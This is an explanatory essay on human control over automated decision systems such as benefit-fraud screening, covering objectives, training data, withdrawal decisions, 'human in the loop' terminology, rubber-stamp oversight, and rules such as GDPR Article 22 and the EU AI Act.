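# Human control over objectives, data and retirement decisions in automated decision systems

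## How people and software share the choices in an automated decision system

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or products, or supplies a score or recommendation used to make them. Public agencies use these systems to assess benefit claims, banks use them to approve credit, and employers use them to filter job applications. Some rely on machine learning, in which software derives a model (a set of numerical rules) from past examples, while others apply rules that people wrote. A person often makes the final decision on an individual case. But before the case arrives, someone has already chosen what information the system will use and what it is designed to find, and those choices shape what the final decision-maker sees.

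Governments differ on how much software must do before a system counts as an automated decision system. Canada uses a broad definition. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that decide by themselves and systems that only score, sort or summarise a file for an officer who then decides. It excludes plain calculation and rules that apply a clear legal requirement, such as a minimum age of 18, because neither replaces anyone's judgment. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) similarly treats decision support as partial automation, and points out that the software has already selected the relevant data and drawn inferences from them by the time a person reads its recommendation. A broad definition suits welfare checks, where software may only pick the claims that a person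 will examine.

### A city with 20,000 claims

Suppose a city receives 20,000 benefit claims a year and has enough staff to review 1,000 of them. One claim in ten contains an error, 2,000 in all. Reviewers who chose claims at random would find about 100 of those errors. The city hopes a model can help them find more.

The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) describes how Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs much of the country's benefit system, screens claims. The department feeds personal data from past claims into a machine learning algorithm, which searches for patterns associated with fraud or error. The resulting model scores new claims. When a claim scores high, the department pauses payment before any person has looked at the claim, then sends it to someone for review. It pays the claims that look correct, investigates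 the others further, and feeds the outcome of each review back into the algorithm.

To copy this arrangement, the city must decide which records to gather. It holds addresses, household details and declared incomes, and could also buy credit data or ask for bank statements. Past claims with known outcomes make up the training data, the examples from which the software derives its model. The input features are the facts about each claim that the model may use, such as declared income or months since the last change of address. Amsterdam built a real system of this kind, called Smart Check. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, it used addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier welfare claims to give each application a risk score. The records a city leaves out matter as much. If our example city keeps no record of irregular working hours, its model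 can hardly distinguish a claimant whose wages vary from one who hides income.

The city must also decide what a record means. For example, an old file shows a declared income €300 below the figure in the tax record, and the caseworker's entry reads "overpaid". The claimant may have lied or misread the form, or her employer may have reported a bonus late. The software receives only the entry, so someone has to decide whether "overpaid" will mean fraud, any kind of error, or only a mismatch between two databases.

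Then comes the matter of what the model predicts. City leaders want public money to reach the right people in the right amounts, and no column in any database holds that. Turning such a broad goal into a task on which a model can train is problem formulation. It ends in a target variable (also known as the label), the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. The target is nearly always a proxy, something measurable that takes the place of what people care about. Two plausible proxies can send reviewers to different doors:

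| | Chance of an overpayment | Amount if there is one | Expected overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | 40% | €200 | €80 |
| Claim B | 10% | €3,000 | €300 |

A model that predicts whether a claim contains an overpayment ranks A first, while one that predicts the euros overpaid ranks B first. Neither is designed to find people the city underpays, since neither target includes underpayment. Amsterdam gave its model a different aim. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that examined the system, the city designed it to replicate the first screening by staff, who check applications for mistakes and pass the worrying ones to an investigator.

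Some software learns by acting and receiving a score for the result. The city then needs a reward function, the formula that produces the score. If the software chooses which claims to send for review and how many of the 1,000 places to fill, the formula might credit every euro recovered, subtract €150 for a caseworker's time, and subtract a further sum, *w*, whenever a review delays payment on a correct claim. Reviewing a claim with a 30% chance of a €1,200 overpayment recovers €360 on average, but in 70% of cases it delays payment on a correct claim. With *w* at €100, the expected score is 360 − 150 − 70 = 140, and the software would learn to send such claims for review. With *w* at €400, the score is 360 − 150 − 280 = −70, and it would learn not to send them. Claims data might help to estimate how a late payment affects a household, but someone still has to decide how much that harm should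 count against money recovered. "Objective" is the general word for what a model learns to predict well or to maximise, whether that is a target variable or a reward function.

The city can test the model before trusting it. An A/B test gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. The city would assign incoming claims at random to the old screening method or the new one, then count the errors that reviewers find in each group. The DWP made a similar comparison for its model of claims for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments of Britain's main working-age benefit. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that the department found the model about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a randomised control sample. If our city matched that ratio, its 1,000 reviews would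 find 300 errors instead of 100, but reviewers would still check 700 correct claims, and 1,700 errors would go unfound. Experienced caseworkers using their own judgement to choose claims might also beat a random sample. The test's outcome also depends on the top-level metric, the measure by which an organisation judges whether a change succeeded. If the city counted upheld complaints instead of errors, the same test could lead it to pick the other version.

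Last, someone has to decide when to stop using a system or version, which is called withdrawal. The right choice is seldom obvious, as a British tool for checking housing benefit, built without machine learning, shows. In the pilot, 64% of the cases it flagged as high risk involved a wrong entitlement. According to a 2024 news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from automated systems, the share was 37% in 2020–21, 34% in 2021–22 and 37% in 2022–23. Yet the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimated that in 2021–22 the tool saved £2.71 for every pound spent on full reviews. The case for withdrawal therefore depended on whether officials gave more weight to the pilot's accuracy or to the savings. The DWP expanded the tool's use. By contrast, the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register lists Amsterdam's system, Smart Check, as out of use, with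 an end date of September 2023.

The four system-level choices are which records to gather, what a record means, what the model predicts or optimises, and when the organisation withdraws the model. Each shapes every output of the system.

### Who does what

In the invented city, an executive sets the budget for 1,000 reviews, approves the model and can end its use. A data scientist prepares the records, trains the model and often picks the features and the target along the way. A caseworker reviews the claims on the list. The claimant supplies much of the data and suffers the consequences of a mistaken check. She can usually contest the decision on her own claim, but she had no part in choosing the target. An outside regulator sets conditions, such as requiring an impact assessment before a system is used or a way to appeal decisions.

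A vendor may have made several of these choices before the city signed a contract. According to Big Brother Watch, a British campaign group, one in three local councils at one time used Risk-Based Verification on claims for housing benefit and council tax support, with software from private companies producing the risk assessments. Different parts of government can also handle different tasks. Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* describes the DWP's housing benefit scheme, in which a central department scores every recipient and sends local authorities a list to review, so the caseworkers who open those files and the people who run the scoring have different employers.

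In its guidance, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) calls the organisation that develops a system the provider, the one that uses it the deployer, and the trained person who supervises it the operator. In our example, the vendor is the provider, the city is the deployer and the caseworker is the operator. To count as an operator, the caseworker must have enough authority to override the system by replacing its output with her own decision.

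It is hard to tell from job titles who makes a particular choice, and the arrangement varies between organisations. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, published by Singapore's data protection authority (PDPC), includes examples. At the payments company Mastercard, staff first give a proposed AI project a risk score based on factors such as its data sources and its effect on individuals. A council of senior officers, data scientists and business representatives reviews the high-risk projects. Low-risk projects go straight to model development, so the initial score determines whether the council considers a project.

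### One claim or all of them

Case-level review means that a person checks, approves or changes the system's output in one case. Most people picture this form of human involvement, and it can help. A caseworker who phones the claimant, for example, may learn about the late bonus and release the payment. But she can act only on the claims on her list, so she cannot help an underpaid family among the 19,000 that the model did not select. Releasing one payment also does not change the target that put the claim on her list. There is a good deal of evidence on how well reviewers do within those limits.

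Three American law professors, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers focus too much on the person involved in a single decision and overlook the people who design the system, select its training data, frame the question it answers and evaluate it afterwards. Whether a person takes part in a decision depends on how much of the process is counted as part of it. They illustrate this with a lift, which has long moved up and down without a human operator, although the passenger still does most of the deciding if the task includes choosing the floor.

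In the benefits example, too, who decides depends on how the task is defined. A caseworker decides if the task is ruling on a flagged claim, but if it is choosing which 1,000 households to check, the model ranks them on terms that someone set months earlier.

### In, on and over the loop

"Human in the loop" is the usual term for a person's role in an automated decision system. The loop was originally a control loop, in which a machine acts on a process, measures the result and acts again. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, traces the idea to the study of supervisory control, where a human operator programs such a machine from time to time and continuously receives information from it. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the phrase in US nuclear policy, which forbids executive agencies to use AI intended to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's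 decision on nuclear weapons.

Its meaning has not stayed fixed on the journey. Singapore's framework and the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) use overlapping labels for different things:

| Label | PDPC | European Commission | In the invented city |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The system only advises; nothing happens until a person acts | A person can intervene in every decision cycle | No claim goes to review until a caseworker confirms the flag |
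| On the loop | A person monitors and can take over; "over the loop" means the same | A person can intervene during design and monitors operation | Software sends claims to review while a supervisor watches and can halt it |
| Out of the loop | No human oversight of how decisions take effect, and no override | No definition | Software sends claims to review and nobody can stop it |
| In command | No definition | A person oversees the system's overall activity and decides when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all | The city's executive decides whether to have a model |

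The definitions of "on the loop" in the second row differ. In Singapore, a supervisor who watches a dashboard but took no part in the design is "on the loop", while the Commission's definition also requires the capability to intervene in design. Only "in command" plainly covers withdrawal. Crootof and colleagues define "in the loop" as involvement in one particular decision, and they deliberately include people who cannot achieve anything there. A person who rubber-stamps a decision (formally approves it without altering the outcome in practice) is therefore still in the loop under their definition.

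The volume of decisions explains some of the variety in how people and software share them. Grab, a ride-hailing company in the PDPC's collection, makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. It judged that no person could review them, so it keeps people out of the loop for single trips but still reviews the model as a whole. Suade Labs, which sells compliance software to financial institutions, keeps a person in the loop for the software's results, because reading them takes legal knowledge, and a person over the loop for tuning the model. The default tuning favours false alarms over missed cases, but some customers preferred the reverse, so the company lets people adjust the setting. This is a system-level choice because it affects all the software's outputs.

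The label given to a system does not determine whose preferences should count. Rahwan argues that a single human controller suits goals that nobody disputes, such as landing a plane safely, but that systems with broad social effects need some way for the people affected to agree on trade-offs. Benefit checks are in the second group, because taxpayers, claimants and the city treasurer could each choose a different value for *w*. Putting a caseworker in the loop would not resolve which value the city should use.

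Human control is therefore better assessed separately for each choice, covering the records, their meaning, the objective and the withdrawal of the model. For each, we can ask who decides it now, what would count as a person deciding it, and which parts software can take over. Asking only whether there is a human in the loop is too coarse. A city can answer yes even though a vendor's default fixes the target and nobody has authority to withdraw the model. It could also answer no even though people argued over every feature and set the date on which the system must end.

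## When a person's choice is decisive

A person's choice is decisive when they know the alternatives and the result would have been different if they had judged otherwise. In the invented city, an executive sets *w*, the penalty for delaying a correct payment. She considers €100 and €400 and picks €100. If she had considered delay more serious, she would have picked €400, and the software would send many fewer claims for review. Her choice is decisive even if all her colleagues agree with it.

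Suppose that she wanted €400 and a clerk typed €100 by mistake. The mistake changes which households face a check, but it doesn't reflect anyone's judgment, because the clerk never compared the two values. To be decisive, a choice must do more than affect the outcome. The person making it must see real alternatives, understand them well enough to compare them, and have authority, time, and the power to reverse the choice later.

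### The five conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, distinguish real options from "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference. A broken stop button is a pseudo-option. Halting a production line for fun is a bad idea, but it is a real option because the line does stop. Likewise, an executive who could change the target variable for €200,000 has a real option, though an expensive one. If the vendor's software can predict only one thing, she has no alternative, even if a form lets her select a target. An alternative that nobody mentions does not help her either. If a data scientist brings her one finished model, she can only accept or refuse it, and she may never learn that another model could have been used to look for underpaid families.

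How much the executive must understand depends on the choice. Sterz and colleagues ask for sufficient knowledge of the situation and accept that a person may be unsure about parts of it. To choose a target, she needs to know that one version sends reviewers to frequent small errors and the other to rarer large ones, but she can leave fitting the model to the data scientist. *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (Davidovic, 2023) applies similar reasoning to explanations. A list of common failures may be enough for someone who only has to use a system safely, but anticipating how it will perform in a new setting may require knowing about its training data.

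A person can understand a system well and still have no authority over it. The AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority, gives the example of a prisoner who applies for parole. His file includes an algorithm's prediction of whether he will reoffend. A judge rules on the request, and the prison officer who carries out the ruling cannot change the prediction or the decision. Expert groups can also lack authority. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in Britain, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS points out that it could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Even people with formal authority may not use it if they fear the consequences of overriding a system that later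 proves right. For this reason the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks whether operators can halt an entire system without risk of reprisal.

A person's choice may not be decisive if they have too little time, even when the other conditions are met. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) cites research on partly self-driving cars in which drivers needed around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. A driver given five seconds has no usable choice, despite having a steering wheel and a licence. Decisions about whole systems rarely have to be made in seconds, but a committee that reviews twenty models in a one-hour meeting has an average of three minutes for each.

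The power to reverse a choice is different, because the executive's choice in January can be decisive without it. But the software applies that choice to 20,000 claims over the year, and some effects appear only in use, such as families falling behind on rent while they wait. If the contract fixes *w* for five years, she cannot act on her better-informed judgment in June. Even if she can change *w*, the new value affects only future checks and does not undo the weeks that a family has already waited.

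Sterz and colleagues write about people who oversee a system to reduce risk, so their list also includes self-control and fitting intentions. A decisive choice needs self-control, since someone too exhausted to pay attention may not weigh the options at all. It does not need good intentions, because an executive who knowingly picks a target that harms claimants has still decided.

### Building, approving, vetoing and being liable

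The person who built a system may have decided very little about it. An engineer can write all the code for a target chosen by a manager who never reads the code. Even if every objective can be traced to a person, that person may have copied it from an earlier project without considering alternatives.

A person's approval is decisive only if she would have refused a proposal she judged wrong. In 2017 the police force in Durham, England, introduced HART, a tool that rated a suspect's risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. This alone does not prove that they approved recommendations without scrutiny, since the tool may often have been right.

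A veto lets its holder remove an option without choosing what replaces it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes a 2015 Tesla proposal that would have required drivers to approve each automatic lane change by clicking an indicator. The driver could refuse a lane change but could not alter how the car determined when to change lanes. Likewise, a city executive who may only accept or reject a vendor's model decides whether the city gets it, but someone else has decided what it predicts.

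Being legally responsible for a choice is weak evidence of having made it, because a legislature or court can assign liability where it likes. A US federal regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and the final authority on its operation. According to Elish, courts have consistently upheld this even though autopilot software controls the aircraft for far more of a typical flight than the pilot does. Davidovic observes that an organisation that only wants someone to hold responsible could assign the role arbitrarily, as long as the assignment was clear.

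### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers and lawyers often discuss these matters under the name "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. Policy-makers had adopted the phrase without a detailed theory of what it meant, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical account of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may lack this control, because they can see every reason to go out and help a person in the street yet be unable to act on those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the process through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human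 control.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is what the system would do if those reasons or facts were different. One example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It sorted new pictures correctly, but it relied on the snow in the background of most wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. The city's model could go wrong in the same way if many past overpayments involved people whose wages varied. It might learn to flag varying wages, which could score well on old claims but still flag an honest claimant with irregular shifts. The officials' wish to leave honest people alone would have no influence on the model.

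Tracing requires that the system's behaviour can be traced to at least one person who helps design or use it and properly understands it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. They need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be incapable of steering when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. The same person must understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody in this example meets the condition, even though each kind of understanding exists somewhere in the organisation.

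This account has much in common with the definition of a decisive choice. Both depend on what would have happened if people had judged differently. Under both, being present or pressing a button is not enough for control, and a person can have control from a distance, so an executive who set *w* in January can control what happens to a claim in June. Control in either sense does not guarantee a good result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, which is why she is culpable.

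Tracking and decisive choice differ in whose judgment matters. Tracking concerns whether the system's behaviour follows human reasons, which may be those of a designer or a legislator. The city's model could therefore be under meaningful human control even if the executive who bought it had no choice. Conversely, she might carefully compare three targets and pick one, but the model might then learn to rely on an irrelevant cue, as an image classifier can with snow in the background. Her choice of target would be decisive, but the system would fail to track her reasons.

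Tracing requires understanding but does not expressly require that anyone compared alternatives. An executive might understand the model thoroughly and accept the blame for it even though a contract prevents her from changing it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want the chain to include people who are able and motivated to prevent unwanted outcomes, which brings their account closer to the conditions of authority and reversal. The definition of a decisive choice is more useful for finding out who settled a particular matter, such as the target or the date of withdrawal, while their account is better for checking whether the finished system does what people meant it to do.

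### What the control is for

Neither account settles who ought to have control. Davidovic argues that calls for meaningful human control commonly leave out its purpose, and that the purpose determines where a person belongs. She distinguishes five:

| Purpose | What it requires of human control | In the invented city |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and precision | People placed wherever evidence shows that they reduce errors | Caseworkers review the claims on which tests show they beat the model |
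| Responsibility and accountability | A clear assignment of who answers for failures, or a record of the reasons for a decision | A named executive answers for wrongful checks |
| Morality and dignity | A person who makes the final decision when the stakes are grave | No family loses its income unless a person decides so |
| Democratic engagement and consent | Affected people who understand enough to consent or object | Claimants help to set *w* |
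| Institutional stability | At times, only the appearance of control | A caseworker's signature reassures the public |

A decisive choice by the executive serves only some of these purposes. For example, it gives claimants no say over *w*. If the city cares only about accurate checks, the evidence might favour giving people less to decide. The last purpose fits least well with the other four, because a signature can reassure the public whether or not it affects anything. Davidovic leaves open whether reassurance is a good reason for human control, but she is right that it is sometimes the actual reason.

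### Control in name only

Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for an otherwise fully automated system that includes people only as a rubber stamp. One of his cases is Facebook's moderation of posts in the 2010s. Software weighed the number, type, urgency and source of complaints about a post before sending it to a moderator. Anecdotal reports suggested that dozens of users had to complain before a person looked at it. The moderator then had a few seconds to decide, and another algorithm checked her decisions for consistency. She could remove a post but could not influence which posts reached her.

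Another of Wagner's cases concerns police who search air passengers based on a statistical score. Officers may in theory ignore a recommendation, but Wagner thinks this is highly unlikely in practice, partly because the force uses search results to calibrate the system. Some officers can later adjust the algorithm based on those results. They have more influence over the system as a whole than over any single search, so looking only at individual searches would underestimate their control.

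Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation: the operator has little time, is poorly qualified, lacks information, has weak support, must adapt to the system, bears heavy liability, or almost never disagrees with the machine. Heavy liability is a sign because the organisation may have included the person mainly to take the blame. The EDPS has taken up the term and recommends that organisations treat a system as though it ran on its own when operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

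A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame and so protecting the technology's reputation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filter whose blockage began the accident.

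Such blame can reach the courts, as a later case shows. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, with her bicycle. The car's software misclassified her, and the Volvo's built-in safety features, including automatic braking, were off because Uber's software was driving. DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reports that prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, and that federal investigators considered a failure on her part the main cause. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation (BusinessLive, 2023). Vasquez had a duty to watch the road, but an operator can be at fault and still serve as a crumple zone. She was the car's last safeguard, and Uber had made the system-level choice to disable Volvo's automatic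 braking before her journey began.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that the public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first one, after inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. She expects operators to become crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents, when the operator is visible and the causes are still unclear.

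Nominal control can also mislead people when nothing has gone wrong. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the loose use of "human in the loop" with greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. They argue that the phrase confuses an engineer's control loop with the everyday sense of keeping someone informed, usually without expecting her to act. A city supervisor who receives a weekly dashboard is in the loop in the everyday sense, but a press release can use the phrase to suggest that she controls the system.

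Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and whether any evidence supports the claim. They consider humanwashing likely if the person has no evident effect, though a capable reviewer of a very accurate system might also have little visible effect. Their paper is an argument about language, and they have not yet measured how common humanwashing is. They propose surveys and workplace observation to find out how often people override software or accept its output.

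### Hard cases

A hiring manager receives 400 applications. Software picks five candidates, and she interviews them and hires one. Her choice among the five is decisive, but the software and whoever set its criteria rejected the other 395. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a harsher case from moral philosophy in which a captain orders a man named Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot and threatens to shoot them all if he refuses. Following the philosopher Frances Kamm, they trace responsibility to the captain, the "choice architect" who arranged the options.

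Restricting a person's options can improve their answers. Sterz and colleagues describe a technique in which software proposes a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the correct one, and a person picks from the set if it holds more than one answer. This made decisions more accurate on certain tasks. However, if the chosen probability is 95%, up to one set in twenty lacks the correct answer, and a person who must pick from that set cannot choose correctly. Similarly, a hiring manager who is shown five candidates can choose someone else only if she can read the rejected applications or change the criteria.

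An unchanged default can result from a decision or from neglect. Suppose the vendor ships the city's software with *w* at €100. If the executive compares other values and keeps €100, her choice is decisive, although the software does not record it. If she never learns that the setting exists, the vendor has chosen for her and for every other customer who overlooks it. Adding more settings does not solve this problem. Wagner mentions a proposal for an "ethical knob" that would let passengers set how far a self-driving car favours their own safety over other people's. The knob would still have a factory setting, which many passengers might never change.

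An inherited objective often began as somebody's decisive choice. Suppose the data scientist who chose the city's target left four years ago. Tracing can still lead back to her, as it leads back to the drunk driver's first glass. But she no longer has authority over the model, and her successors, who do, may not know what she rejected or why. This resembles the split between the programmers and the commanders, except that the two groups here worked years apart. The successors can make the choice their own by learning the alternatives and deciding whether to keep the target, provided that they could change it. Until they do, the city is relying on her judgment, which she can no longer revise in light of later events.

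The definition seems to fail for committees. In a committee of seven, one member's vote changes the result only if the other six split three against three. If those six voted independently and at random, that would happen about 31% of the time. If each had a 90% chance of supporting the proposal, it would happen about 1.5% of the time. Applying the test to one member at a time would imply that nobody decided a unanimous vote. It makes more sense to apply it to the whole committee and ask whether the result would have differed if the committee had judged otherwise. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility for the same risk. They leave group responsibility out of their definition for simplicity, but say it could be added.

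A committee can still lack a decisive choice as a body if its staff bring it only one model, or if its rules let the software's output stand unless every member objects. The EDPS checklist therefore calls for a documented way to break ties when overseers disagree with each other or with a high-confidence system output. If ties go to the system, it in effect makes the decision whenever two reviewers disagree.

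The last case is a caseworker who has approved 1,000 recommendations in a row. By Wagner's criteria she looks like a rubber stamp, because he expects people with real agency to change decisions regularly. Yet if all the recommendations were sound, a conscientious expert would have approved them too, and a quota of disagreements would only introduce errors. Her control depends on whether she would have rejected a bad recommendation. Her record doesn't show whether she would have, and experiments on analysts who follow AI suggestions give reason not to assume it.

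An organisation can test whether a caseworker's approvals reflect her own judgment by changing what she sees. The EDPS checklist recommends planting anomalies among real cases, where this would harm nobody, and periodically testing operators without the system's help. Her long run of approvals reflects judgment if she catches 18 of 20 planted errors, but not if she approves all 20. Sterz and colleagues also mention showing people the software's output only after they have decided for themselves. This would suit an executive who approves every new version of a model but sees too few for planted errors to be practical. The city could ask her to write down what she wants the model to predict before the data team shows her its proposal.

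## Human review of individual decisions

Most law and policy on automated decisions applies human control to individual cases. For example, an official must approve the refusal of a benefit before it takes effect, or the person refused can ask someone to review the decision. This suits existing legal systems, since courts usually hear one person's complaint about one decision. It also looks like a fair compromise. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that people expect officials to apply the same rules to everyone and also to take account of individual circumstances. A law that requires both software and a caseworker with the final say seems to combine the software's consistency with the caseworker's flexibility.

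Caseworkers do not set the scores they review. Whether their reviews amount to control of the system depends on what the law requires them to do and whether they can do it.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

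Green notes that, read literally, the word "solely" lets an organisation avoid the restriction by adding any person to the process, even one who rubber-stamps the output. Data protection authorities in the EU and Britain responded with guidance that token human involvement does not count.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it had weighed the applicant's data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might not get an explanation from anyone, because the bank did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA would not count as having made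 a decision.

This ruling puts duties on the organisation that produces the score, which is closer to the people who chose the data and the target. But the applicant's rights concern only her own score, so she cannot use Article 22 to make the agency predict something different for everyone.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Organisations may automate most decisions that significantly affect people if they inform the person and let them object and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

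Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal agencies, bases its requirements for human involvement on the level of impact. Agencies may issue low-impact decisions without direct human involvement. For systems with a high or very high impact, the 2021 version that Green quotes requires human intervention at specific points and states that "the final decision must be made by a human".

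Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Stopping a system affects every case, so Article 14 comes closer than the other rules to giving overseers control of the whole system, but it gives them no say in what the model is built to predict.

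| Rule | What a person must be able to do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Reconsider a solely automated decision when the affected person asks | In force since 2018; amendments under negotiation |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The same, with "meaningful" involvement as the test of whether a decision is solely automated | These provisions in force since February 2026 |
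| Canada's Directive | Make the final decision where the impact is high or very high | In force for federal agencies |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Understand, override and stop a high-risk system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |

Article 14 would have applied to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for these systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was that Europe's standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical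 standards that would help companies comply. They had published one of these standards by October 2026.

Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed wording that would make it easier to justify a fully automated decision as necessary for a contract, even if a person could have made it. On 21 October 2026, member states agreed their position on the wider package of data protection changes, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations between the EU institutions come next, so the existing text still applies.

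### What Green found in 41 policies

Green uses "oversight" to mean human review of individual cases. He collected 41 documents that require or recommend it for government algorithms: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk assessment tools in American criminal justice and child protection. Twenty of the 41 restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for human involvement to be "meaningful".

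He argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection. Restrictions on solely automated decisions miss most of the controversial systems, because in courts and child protection a person already makes the final decision. A right to human intervention relies on people whom a decision has already harmed to ask for it, and many of them will not know that the right exists.

Discretion helps only if officials use it well. Green cites extensive research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and scrutinise cases less. People miss problems when the system gives no alert, and they follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In London, police officers reviewing live facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong.

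American judges, by contrast, often depart from the advice of risk assessment tools, mostly to detain people whom the tool recommended for release. Several studies also found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Frequent disagreement with a tool is therefore poor evidence of good oversight. A judge who detains more people than the tool recommends may care more about public safety, so her overrides are not necessarily mistakes. Racial differences in the treatment of people with the same score are harder to explain innocently.

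The documents that call for meaningful involvement do not define it precisely, but Green finds that reviewers are expected to be able to disagree with the software, to understand it, and to weigh all the relevant information. Experiments give little support to the idea that reviewers who understand the software will reliably catch its mistakes. Explanations sometimes made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong, and in one study people were worse at spotting a model's mistakes when the model was more transparent. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

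Requiring review can also make a poor system easier to adopt. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because there is no reason to show judges a score that may never change a sentence, and the court's doubts about the score's accuracy remain if it may.

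Some of Green's evidence shows that people can catch mistakes, at least in certain workplaces. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores reports of child neglect and abuse to help staff decide which families to investigate. An evaluation found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

### When people stop checking

Whether human reviewers catch a system's mistakes depends partly on how often the system is right. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) describes how people who supervise a reliable system become complacent, rely on it too much, or hesitate to challenge it. Supervisors stay alert when a system is plainly bad, so the danger lies in systems that are good enough to be trusted but still make mistakes that matter. The paper recommends that organisations generally keep algorithmic tools out of high-stakes decisions unless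 the tools are significantly better than people at the task. Where they are, it recommends giving people the parts of the work that people do better, instead of having them monitor the tool.

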